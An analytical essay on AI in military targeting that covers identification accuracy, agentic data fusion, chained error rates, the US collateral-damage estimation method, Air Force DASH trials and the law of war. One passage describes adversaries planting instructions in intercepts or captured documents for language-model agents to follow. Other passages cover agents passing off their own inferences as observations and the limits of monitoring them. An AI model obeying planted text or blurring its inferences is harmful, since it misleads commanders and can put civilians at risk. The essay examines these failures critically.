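Finally, someone has to decide that the evidence is enough. The published doctrine gives no percentage for how certain they must be. In the find step, staff can answer "unknown", in which case they keep looking. They also estimate how long the target will stay exposed, so the decision to stop looking weighs the chance of being wrong against the chance of losing the target.

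People get these judgments wrong too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Airbus A300, killing all 290 people on board. Johnson and colleagues use the case to show how hard such decisions are under stress and time pressure. It is also a good reason to compare machines with analysts who make mistakes rather than with perfect ones.

### How accurately machines identify things

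SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from a US think tank that wants faster adoption of AI, names two proven uses of computer vision: change detection, which finds departures from a known baseline across a wide area, and persistent monitoring of an object. Such software could detect a truck appearing on the road and keep a box drawn around it. Identifying what is under the tarpaulin is harder. SCSP also reports that American agencies still rely mainly on people to analyse imagery, and it regards this reliance as a strategic vulnerability.

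An interviewee told The Cipher Brief that identifying a military target in an image is harder than matching a traveller's face at an airport. The face fills about 80 percent of the airport camera's picture, whereas a military target fills a tiny fraction of the image and its owner is trying to hide it.

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, the data showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent.

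Earlier figures were sometimes higher, which does not mean that the software got worse. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives about 80 percent for an algorithm that labelled people, vehicles and buildings in drone video, one week into its first combat trials in the Middle East. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book on Maven, models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Snow in Ukraine and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off also caused trouble. Accuracy depends on the place, the season and the kind of object, so a commander who hears "80 percent" needs to know where the testers measured it.

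Newer claims about AI's accuracy come without figures. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that advanced AI sifts data faster, "and often more accurately, than any analyst alone". In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which builds Maven's vision models, lists improving them "to meet or exceed" human performance among its achievements. Its director told Defense One (2025) that the time between an object's appearance and its detection as a potential target had fallen by 80 percent, but that figure measures speed rather than accuracy.

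The 2024 figures are therefore still the best public comparison, but they are probably out of date because vision models have improved a lot since then. The Pentagon has not released enough information to show whether the models have caught up with analysts on hidden targets in bad weather. A comparison of analysts with and without the software would be more useful still, since that is the choice a command faces.

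"Accuracy" is also ambiguous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, and a detector finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 495. It has labelled about 95 percent of all vehicles correctly, but only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15 percent, are for launchers. Because launchers are rare, even a small error rate among ordinary trucks produces more false alarms than correct ones. The published figures of 60 and 84 percent lack the detail to show whether the errors were missed launchers or mislabelled trucks, a difference that matters greatly for civilians.

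A model's confidence may not match its accuracy. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting tool that in 2021 was correct about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the result, called the tool "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. Any system that refers decisions to a person when the software's confidence is low would have failed badly with that tool.

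### What an agent takes over, and when it asks

In the launcher case, single-step software would have marked the truck and left the rest to people. An agent told to find the launcher could make all five judgments itself. It could send the drone after the truck, match the film to the radar contact, read the intercept as confirmation, follow the truck past the hill and conclude it had enough evidence.

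*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of sources as a transfer of decision rights, because whoever picks the sources determines what a commander can reason about. In one of its scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of the sea for a group of ships. The agent decides where the map has gaps and which sensors to query to fill them, so the map's completeness depends partly on the agent's own assessment of what is missing.

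When the watch changes in the same scenario, the agent hands the next officer its observations together with its own inferences from earlier observations, without marking which are which. Suppose it guessed at 09:30 that the load was a launcher and noted "launcher moving south". At noon that note appears next to the radar contacts and looks just like them. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing in current practice triggers a new test.

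Richard and colleagues also point to research showing that language models can mistake text they retrieve for instructions. An enemy could therefore plant instructions in intercepts, captured documents or social media posts. An enemy can also use a decoy to fool an ordinary fusion program, but not to give it instructions.

Richard and colleagues drew these inferences from how agents work and checked them against 240 published testing practices, mostly American, British and NATO. They ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have closed some of the gaps. Still, the mechanisms are simple, and a purchaser could test for each of them.

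The most important decision for human control is when to consult a person. Engineers who build a fixed pipeline can write a rule, such as requiring an analyst to check any identification below 80 percent confidence. Anyone can read the rule and count how often it applies. An agent may apply it more flexibly. In an example from Davidovic, the agent has a record of tree shade altering the colour of a similar vehicle, so it either accepts a lower confidence or sends another sensor, without going back to the operator. A good analyst might do the same, but when the system makes this choice, it influences which of its own mistakes people see.

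Davidovic thinks that explicit rules don't solve this, because a language model would still interpret them. That is true of rules written into the model's instructions, but not of a gate in ordinary code that blocks a file until a named analyst has opened it. Her own proposals also include parts that no language model interprets. A coded gate can guarantee that the agent asks the analyst, but most of her argument is about what the agent shows the analyst, which is a separate matter.

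### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic starts from four features that make language-model agents attractive for fusing data:

- *Initiative*: the agent can task sensors, switch to another kind of analysis and choose when to seek human input.
- *Interpretation*: it can reason over material that nobody has put into a standard format. A drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a "small convoy", and an intercepted fuel request implies a different number of trucks. An agent might conclude that the mismatch itself is significant.
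- *Goal-directedness*: it turns an order into sub-goals and reorders them as things change. From "maintain air superiority over sector 7" it might derive tasks for surveillance, threat identification and interception, and then put a new radar track at the top of the queue.
- *Dynamic memory*: it uses past observations to read new ones. It might have rated an area low-threat six hours ago and raise the rating now because a similar pattern preceded an ambush.

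Each feature, she argues, moves authority from people to software. She distinguishes epistemic authority, the right and obligation to form the beliefs that matter, from normative authority, the right and power to make morally and legally weighty choices. A goal-directed agent, for instance, restates what the commander wanted. An agent with dynamic memory may respond differently to two situations that look identical to the operator, who can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

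The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. When such agents fuse and analyse data, initiative and interpretation pass from people to software.
2. Fusion and analysis are often the main reason why a strike hits target X and not target Y.
3. Human judgment does its job only if it forms a key part of the explanation and justification of the outcome.
4. International governance frameworks require context-appropriate human judgment.
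5. So militaries cannot use these agents for fusion in lethal operations and also meet that requirement.

Premise 2 is most convincing for targets of opportunity. In the launcher case, fusion is nearly the whole reason for striking the truck. A building that a board validated in March would be struck mostly because of older analysis, so an agent that only confirmed its coordinates on the morning of the strike would have displaced much less human judgment.

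Premise 3 is her own, and she offers it as a minimum that people with very different views could accept. She has in mind the factors "we would reach for first" in explaining an outcome. That is a fairly demanding minimum, because a strike usually has several causes, and a commander's decision to accept a risk to civilians can be an important one without being the first that comes to mind.

Premise 4 has a gap. The draft text she quotes from the UN talks requires human judgment and control over the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons, but an agent that fuses data and leaves the strike to an officer isn't obviously such a weapon. Her other main source, a report by the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, fits better because it covers the whole life of a military AI system, but its guidance isn't binding.

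### Three objections and her replies

Davidovic accepts that people don't need to decide at every step. But she argues that even if people exercised judgment when they designed and tested the agent, its sub-goals and changing memory put that judgment too far from the outcome to explain it. She gives no measure of how far is too far, a question she calls one of the most important in the debate.

She also overstates the case when she concludes that the intent of developers and commanders could not sufficiently explain any outcome. If a commander orders an agent to find launchers and it finds one, the order explains a great deal. Her reply is strong for mistakes, such as when the agent takes a bus for a launcher. The order then explains almost nothing, and someone has to look at what happened between the order and the misidentification. These are also the cases where people most want to know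 who judged what.

The second objection, which Davidovic takes seriously, is that people could supervise the agents as they work. She replies that no person could follow that much processing in real time, so another AI would have to monitor the agents, and it would make interpretations of its own. The people at the top would then be judging whether the agents perform as expected, rather than whether a particular truck is a launcher. She leaves open whether that would be good enough.

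Stanley told Congress that one Pentagon platform had deployed over 60,000 agents across the department for all kinds of work. A Pentagon intelligence security official conceded in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

Supervisors could check a random sample of cases instead of watching everything. A command could give human analysts the raw evidence for one case in fifty and compare their conclusions with the agent's. This would show how often the agent errs and on what, without requiring a second agent. It would do little for the other 49 cases, where no person has judged the evidence. Whether sampling is enough therefore depends on why human judgment is wanted. Sampling helps somewhat with safety but does very little to make someone answerable for a particular strike.

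The third objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Governments rely on this argument, as the Department of War does for Agent Network. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the same type of gun the killer used, but leaves out that the suspect has an alibi on video. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith. An innocent person faces a murder charge mainly because of what the officer put in the file and left out of it, and the prosecutor's signature explains very little.

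The analogy shows that whoever selects the evidence can settle the outcome while someone else makes the formal decision, but not that this always happens. Unlike a video alibi, most facts that a summary leaves out wouldn't reverse a decision by themselves. A prosecutor can also ask whether there is an alibi or request the officer's notes.

Commanders have always reasoned over summaries that somebody else prepared. This is a bigger difficulty for Davidovic's claim that reasoning over a subset of data chosen by an AI agent is not human judgment in any substantive sense. If relying on information selected by others rules out judgment, commanders were not exercising judgment before AI either.

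She could reply that analysts made the earlier selection, so there was human judgment in the chain even if the commander supplied little of it. That seems right, but it is a narrower claim than hers. The analysts' judgment disappears, while the commander's is about as good or bad as before, until something goes wrong and the commander asks who looked at the truck and why they thought it was a launcher. Previously, a person could answer. An agent can also answer, but its answer may be a plausible account written afterwards rather than the reason it acted.

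The analogy makes the military case look better than it is, because the suspect has a lawyer who will bring up the video before the trial, while nobody in the kill chain represents the people in the truck.

Davidovic bases much of her account on what Lattice could do with a language model at its core, but Lattice is not publicly known to have one. Her argument applies to a system only to the extent that the system lets an agent choose and combine the evidence.

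### Four links at 95 percent

Even if every step is good, a chain of steps is worse than any one of them. For the launcher, the staff need four things to be true:

1. The vehicle on the radar and the truck on the film are the same.
2. The load under the tarpaulin is a launcher.
3. The truck that came out from behind the hill is the one that went in.
4. The truck still carries the load.

If the system gets each of these four links right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 percent. In almost one case in five, at least one link is wrong. But the system checked the load last, and the screen may well show 95 percent, the figure for that check.

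The 95 percent figure means that there is one chance in 20 that the launcher has gone, assuming that this is the right truck and that its load was ever a launcher. An officer may misread the figure as one chance in 20 of hitting the wrong thing.

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. Fog that hides the load also makes it easier to confuse two trucks. If each link is still right 95 percent of the time overall, the chance that all four are right is between 80 percent, if no two links ever fail together, and 95 percent, if they always fail together, so the number on the screen is the best case. Richard and colleagues add that each output in an agent's chain becomes the next input, and that correlated errors can make test results look more certain than they are.

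A weak link does more damage than correlation, even when the other three links are excellent. If the second link's accuracy is the analysts' 84 percent from the 2024 data instead of 95 percent, the chain is right about 72 percent of the time. That falls to 51 percent with Maven's 60 percent, and to 26 percent with the 30 percent for poor conditions. These results are only illustrations, because the rates came from other tasks.

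Fusion can also make a conclusion safer, which is the best reason for doing it. Suppose two sensors each mistake a covered truck for a launcher 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both make the mistake in only one case in 400. The whole gain depends on that independence. If the second report is a summary of the first, the error rate is still one in 20, even though the file lists two sources. An agent that reads its own note from 09:30 as a fresh report would create this false agreement, and so would a tired analyst who forgot where a report came from.

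### Signs that fusion has gone wrong

An officer who receives a fused file cannot redo the analysis, but can look for signs that something is missing from it.

Sensors often disagree about the speed, position and number of objects. When a file shows no disagreement, the case may be very clear, or a program may have merged conflicting reports into a single figure. If the radar suggested two vehicles and the drone showed one, the officer should see both reports and the reason for preferring one of them.

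Sources may be undated, and a symbol on a map looks the same whether the report behind it is ten minutes or ten years old. Outdated intelligence is central to the preliminary account of the Minab school strike. The relevant date is when a sensor or a person last observed the object. Software can refresh the record much later, which makes an old observation look new.

The system may also keep no record of what it discarded, which is the hardest gap to notice. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, would require an agent that assesses threats to accompany its estimate with "the chain of evidence supporting it". That is better than a bare number because an officer can trace each claim to its source, but a chain of supporting evidence leaves out evidence against the estimate. A useful record would also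 list the reports the agent opened and set aside, the explanations it rejected, and the places where it could have sent a sensor but didn't.

Such a record helps only readers with the time and skill to use it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case built from technologies that its makers say are in use, follows an analyst who must confirm that a man belongs to an enemy force. Software has scored him seven out of ten, the threshold for membership. The analyst can open the evidence: social media posts, phone contacts, camera sightings and an intercepted text in a dialect that the analyst doesn't speak. The duty translator is unavailable. With three minutes to review everything, the analyst looks at only part of it before confirming the score.

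## Target: choosing the weapon and weighing civilian harm

Suppose the analysts have concluded that the truck is a launcher, and it has parked for the night in a village, beside a two-storey workshop. The operations staff must work out which weapon would destroy it, who else is nearby, whether any rule protects the place and whether the weapon's path is clear. Software can help with all of this. The staff must also combine these findings to judge whether striking this target now, with this weapon, is worth the expected harm, given the plan and the alternatives.

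### From a target to an option

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide weapon matching into four steps. Staff find the target's weak points, pair each with a weapon or a non-lethal means, discard the pairings that are not feasible, and estimate the effects of the rest. A pairing may be infeasible for reasons unrelated to the weapon, such as the target being in a country where the force has no authority to strike. The estimated effects include harm to people nearby and later consequences, such as diplomatic damage or the cost of rebuilding.

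Specialists were using computer models to choose weapons long before AI agents existed. They enter the target's size, shape and hardness and the conditions of delivery, and the model predicts how effective the weapon will be. The Joint Chiefs warn that small changes in the situation can upset these predictions. According to Klare, Maven also proposed munitions in the Iran war.

Staff must then check the target against the latest no-strike list. A program can do that instantly, but the list may not include every protected building. In their instruction on no-strike lists and collateral damage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) therefore also tell analysts to search any available imagery for protected places missing from the list. If the analyst has no imagery less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the extra risk.

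The list can also change in ways that a search does not reveal. If fighters take over a school, the database keeps the school's protected record and gains a second one that marks it as hostile. If the school shows no sign of returning to its old use after 12 months, commands should work with the intelligence agencies to remove the protected record. The agencies should keep the removed entry under review, but a program that searches the database will then find only a military target.

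Finally, staff "deconflict" the strike by making sure that no friendly troops, aircraft or shells will be in the weapon's way. This task suits software well because it mostly involves comparing positions and times, but the software can account only for movements that somebody has reported or a sensor has tracked.

### How the US method estimates civilian harm

The 2015 instruction also sets out the standard American method for collateral damage estimates. A later edition is classified, according to Defense Daily, but a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that staff still learn the method to a common standard. It has five levels:

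| Level | What the analyst does | What a "low" result permits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Confirms that the target is identified and valid, then looks for civilian use, chemical hazards and anything civilian within the widest hazard area | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | Repeats the search with the smaller hazard area of precision-guided weapons | Precision-guided weapons |
| 3 | Repeats it for a particular weapon and fuze | That weapon, used that way |
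| 4 | Considers how nearby buildings are built, and usually requires the weapon to explode underground or inside the target | That weapon, with tighter restrictions |
| 5 | Estimates casualties by day, by night and during special events | A strike within the casualty limit, perhaps only at certain hours |

At the first four levels, the analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, estimated civilian harm is low and the analysis usually stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, where stricter limits on the weapon shrink the area. Those limits can make the mission riskier for the crew or more likely to fail. Targets with both military and civilian uses always go to level 5, and analysts count everyone inside them as civilian unless intelligence is more specific.

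At levels 1 to 3, the standard for "low" is a less than 10 percent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open, so people may still be hurt.

At level 5, the analyst makes this calculation for each affected building:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon's setting and how exposed the people are. Suppose the strike would affect half of the workshop's 6,000 square feet, and the factor is 0.25. If the reference table gives ten people per 1,000 square feet by day and two by night, the analyst estimates 7.5 casualties by day and 1.5 by night, then rounds these up to eight and two. With a limit of five casualties, the method would permit the strike only at night.

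Now suppose the workshop has started a night shift with as many workers as the day shift. The arithmetic is still correct, but the estimate for the night should be eight. Analysts may replace the table's figures with observations of people's daily routine, but that helps here only if they notice the night shift. A program can fill in the worksheet in a second, but it will rely on the same table figures unless a person or sensor has observed the workshop.

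The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence can't be predicted, weapon malfunctions, and secondary explosions, the last of which is a serious omission when the target is a truck full of rockets. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. In those cases, the estimate describes the surroundings of the wrong object.

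### How an estimate chooses who decides

Under the 2015 method, the rules of engagement could set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which was five in the workshop example. If the estimates for every period exceeded this limit, the target became "5 High" and needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. In the example, the local commander can approve a night strike on the launcher if the workshop has no night shift, but if it has one, both estimates are eight and the strike needs the higher approval.

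The Pentagon removed the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, formerly an adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without one, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Some cases still go up the chain of command under the regional command's criteria.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid commanders to decide solely by "a mechanistic or numeric process", and the 2015 instruction gives most of the reasons. The underlying data are uncertain, nobody can predict exactly who will be in a building, and staff must never present the estimate as a precise casualty count. The estimate also covers only civilian harm, which commanders must weigh against military advantage. Eight casualties could be excessive for an empty supply truck but not for a launcher about to fire on a city, and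 no table converts military advantage into an acceptable number of casualties. By the same reasoning, under the instruction a high estimate should not be the sole justification for holding fire on a lawful target.

In practice, the estimate of civilian harm still strongly influences who makes the decision. If an error makes it too low, the case may never reach the senior official who might have questioned it.

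Software that searches through many options can make this worse. Suppose ten options would all exceed the limit, but each has a 20 percent chance of being wrongly estimated below it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one option appears acceptable is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. A program that recommends the option with the lowest estimate will then recommend one that exceeds the limit. The real figure would be smaller, because options assessed with the same tables share many of the same errors. People search too. An analyst with an undesirably high estimate is supposed to discuss other options with a weapons specialist, but they don't have time to try hundreds. Searching also finds options that really are safer, so the remedy is to check the lowest estimate again with fresh evidence.

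### Three correct outputs and a missing judgment

In a version of the village example with no night shift, one program ranks the launcher first among the night's targets because it threatens a river crossing planned for dawn. A second recommends a bomb with a 90 percent chance of destroying it. A third estimates two civilian casualties, which is below the limit. Each program works properly, and the officer approves the strike.

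But headquarters has just postponed the crossing by two days, and nobody has updated the guidance behind the ranking. A drone could watch the truck until it leaves the village, which would give a 70 percent chance of destroying it with no civilian casualties. Neither the second program nor the third evaluated this option, because the second compared only weapons and the third estimated only the harm from the bomb it was given.

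Considered alone, the strike has a 90 percent chance of success and two expected casualties. Compared with waiting, it adds two expected casualties and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, which is ten casualties for each additional launcher destroyed. The officer might reasonably strike anyway, for example if the launcher could fire on another town before morning, but the three outputs do not include this comparison with waiting.

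The question has more chances to come up when a human staff does the work, because the collateral damage analyst has to work with the weapons specialist, and either may have heard about the postponement. They can also miss it, particularly at night and in a hurry, but connecting the programs by data link removes the conversation in which someone might have mentioned it.

Engineers could instead build one program that compares all the options, including waiting. To rank them, it would need a weight for civilian casualties against the chance of destroying a launcher. Someone would have to choose that weight in advance, for villages and launchers in general. That would let a commander set it calmly and lawyers inspect it. But if the officer simply accepts the top-ranked option, the decision rests on a numeric process, which the doctrine forbids.

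### What the Air Force has tested

The best public evidence on software for this step comes from a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force divides battle management into functions, and teams of programmers have about two weeks to build and test tools for one of them. In May 2026 a larger trial, MASH, combined three functions. In each trial from DASH 2 to MASH, six companies and one military team built the tools.

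| Trial | Task | Operators | Speed | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions to consider against an object | US and Canadian | Decision time cut sevenfold | Three times as many valid answers, with errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Battle-management crews | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Accuracy on par with people's |
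| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft whole courses of action | US, Canadian and British | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97 percent workable, people 48 percent |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | About 10 minutes a task, against 50 to 60, by one captain's account | No share of workable options published |

The first trial came closest to testing the integrating judgment. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force press release, describes the function tested as determining which actions are "possible, permissible, and desirable". Fuel and range largely determine what is possible, and the rules of engagement largely determine what is permissible, but what is desirable depends on the plan and the alternatives. The battle managers worked through a scenario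 unaided, then through a similar one with the software, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

In DASH 2, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem from each tool, and checking the 300 for a single problem at a minute each would take five hours.

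Some of the AI's solutions in Air Force tests were bad. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude says a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. An experienced operator can spot that mistake, and a programmer can fix it. The Department of War reports that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. It is much harder to spot an option that would work but isn't worth the civilian harm.

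The DASH 3 result is the most impressive but also needs the most qualification. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, gives figures of 97 and 48 percent, but the 97 is for the best tool only. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately put the operators under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems that crossed air, space, sea and cyber operations, with about 20 pages to read beforehand. The developers of the winning tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative documents into a form the tool could use.

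The comparison was therefore between well-prepared software and people working outside their specialities. A real war would also produce unfamiliar problems, but without such tidy data. The simulation did not fully include weather, so organisers added its effects by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

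The Air Force scored the options itself. In its published accounts, it does not name the people who judged whether an option was workable, say whether they knew which options came from software, or report any score for civilian harm. According to Ohlund, the DASH 3 tools accounted for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. A "viable and tactically valid" plan is one that could work, but a careful commander might still reject it.

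MASH is the closest public example to the three programs in the village. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that each run used three tools from different teams in sequence, with software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passing data between them. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added supporting forces. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Ohlund comparing the software to a staff officer who prepares a "menu of decisions" for a general, though a human staff officer can also tell the general that the crossing has been postponed.

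Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the next DASH trial, in July 2026, included rules of engagement that changed during the scenario. Ohlund said the series was moving towards ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. Such problems would come much closer to testing the integrating judgment, provided civilian harm is among the trade-offs. The published account gives no figures on decision quality.

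### Proportionality and precaution

The law of war imposes two duties at this step. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precaution* requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or reduce civilian harm, including by choosing a suitable weapon and method. Lawyers judge both by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, so a wrong estimate does not by itself make a strike unlawful.

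The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that decision-support systems keep people in the process but increasingly leave them to approve outputs. Speed, volume and smooth interfaces remove the "friction" that gives staff a chance to verify information, have doubts and make legal assessments. In the village case, a ten-minute delay might have been enough for news of the postponement to arrive.

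Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that the legal standard could weaken. If most commanders work at machine speed, a few seconds of checking may come to seem like all that was feasible, and more civilian deaths may pass as reasonable mistakes. They present this as a risk and cite no court that has lowered the standard. The standard could also become stricter. Once a program can compare hundreds of options in seconds, a commander who struck by day will find it harder to argue that checking the estimate for a night strike was not feasible.

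Better estimates could protect civilians more directly. When time is short, aircrew or observers on the ground may make a collateral damage estimate and report it by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded form of the method that creates more risk, and it typically leaves out level 4. Software could run the full calculation in the same few seconds, try other aim points and strike times, and check the latest no-strike list. It could also combine the results of past strikes to correct tables that are regularly wrong.

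Woodcock and Dorsey reject the simple argument that AI is desirable if it makes fewer errors than people, because harm results from people and software working together. That is a good reason to test whole teams, with and without the software, on how much civilian harm their decisions would cause. The DASH trials already compare teams this way on speed and validity, so measuring civilian harm would not require a new kind of experiment.

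More accurate estimates would not necessarily reduce civilian casualties, however. Defense Daily quotes an argument that recalibrating the American method would give commanders more freedom where current estimates are too high and correct the error where they are too low. Lowering the high estimates would permit strikes that are now blocked or referred to higher commanders, while raising the low ones would block some strikes that are now allowed. The effect on civilians depends on which error is more common, and on whether commanders use the greater precision to reduce harm or to strike more targets just below the casualty limit.

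## Engage: the approvals that remain

The operations staff propose hitting the launcher in the village tonight with one bomb, and they estimate two civilian casualties. Someone has to approve or reject the strike. Governments defend this approval more firmly than any other human part of the chain, and it will probably stay in human hands longer than most of the analysis that leads up to it. Three other human decisions are also likely to remain, because each belongs to a commander or a crew rather than to an analyst: what criteria a commander sets beforehand, whether to approve a target list, and whether to abort.

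The table applies the Joint Chiefs' 2018 doctrine to a chain in which software performs most of the tasks between these approvals. This is an interpretation, since the doctrine does not discuss such a chain.

| Approval | Who holds it | What it covers | What it takes as given | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria set beforehand | Joint force commander, within national direction | Every target of a certain kind | That people and software can recognise the kind from its description | Older criteria stay in force |
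| Target list | Joint force commander or a delegate | Every target on the list | That each file is right and still current | No planned strike |
| Strike order | Holder of engagement authority, then the engaging unit | Usually one target, one weapon and one time | Identification, location, weapon choice and casualty estimate | No strike |
| Abort | Crew or weapon operator, and any commander who can reach them | A strike already under way | That somebody will notice a reason to stop | The strike goes ahead |

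If a strike requires an officer's order, it does not happen when the officer is confused, busy or cut off from the network, but if the officer can only abort it, the strike goes ahead. A military could therefore replace strike orders with a power to abort and keep a person at the same screen, yet change the outcome whenever that person does nothing. How long the power to abort lasts also depends on the weapon, since a crew can steer certain missiles away after launch but cannot call back a free-falling bomb.

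Criteria are the easiest of the four to overlook because the commander sets them before any truck is in view. Suppose the criteria give priority to "vehicles carrying rockets". Whoever turns that phrase into software settings, or the agent that interprets it, decides whether a truck with a long covered load qualifies. The commander approved the phrase but may never learn how the software applied it.

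### One signature, many strikes

A strike order for the village covers one truck, one bomb and one night. Approving a list of targets is a different kind of decision. Suppose a list has 200 targets, and each file has a 98 percent chance of being right. The commander can reasonably believe any one file, but should expect about four of the 200 to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole list is right is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 percent. A commander who signs the list accepts an error rate. That can be a serious human decision, and in a large war it may be unavoidable, but the commander has not necessarily judged any particular building.

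In the Iran war, US forces used AI to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic. That averages one target every 2.9 minutes. Commanders could have reached this rate by signing four daily lists of 500 targets, or by issuing 2,000 separate orders from several command posts working in parallel. The published figure is consistent with either method, although the degree of human control would differ greatly between them.

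The widest approvals cover an area and a period. A commander might send out armed drones to destroy any rocket launcher inside a ten-kilometre square between midnight and six, up to a limit of four. The commander can tighten the limits on target type, place, time and number of strikes until the approval resembles an order for a single strike. With loose limits, nobody weighs the harm of each attack. If a launcher parks beside a workshop at five in the morning, nobody compares the threat it poses with the harm to workers on the night shift, because the approval was given before anyone knew where the launcher would stop. The commander has to weigh that harm in advance, for the worst place a launcher might park, or keep the drones away from places where people live.

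Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, told Task & Purpose that landmines are an older example of the same problem, because a mine cannot tell friend from foe and is hard to recall once in place. Whoever lays a mine in effect approves a strike on whatever sets it off, for as long as the explosive works.

### What the US directive requires

The main American rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023. It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is older than the 2023 revision. In an annotated copy of the directive, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) called the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and wrote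 that changing it would have been very significant.

The directive's sentence on judgment requires less than people often assume, because it applies to the weapon's design. A weapon that gives its operator the means to judge a strike can comply even when the operator approves everything unread. According to the Department of War's summary, the directive also requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. An operator who approves everything unread may well break that rule, but it covers care and legality rather than judgment.

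"Appropriate levels" has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. The vagueness is defensible because a ship's gun defending against an incoming missile cannot wait for an order, whereas a bomb aimed at a parked truck usually can, and one fixed level of judgment would be wrong for at least one of them. But it also leaves outsiders with no standard for showing that the level of judgment in a particular strike was too low.

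The sentence refers to judgment over "the use of force" and does not mention identification, so a department that wanted to read it narrowly could apply it to the strike order alone. One could argue that the phrase also covers the fix step, because nobody can judge a use of force without judging what the target is.

None of this requires a person to approve each strike. The directive subjects autonomous weapons to review but does not ban them, and the drones hunting launchers between midnight and six could pass that review.

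The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters most for the middle of the kill chain, because software that fuses sensor reports, ranks targets and drafts a strike order does not release anything. If an officer then orders a strike with a guided bomb, the directive governs the bomb, probably as a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets an operator has selected. Under the directive, the target still counts as the operator's selection if the officer took the top entry on a machine's list without considering the others.

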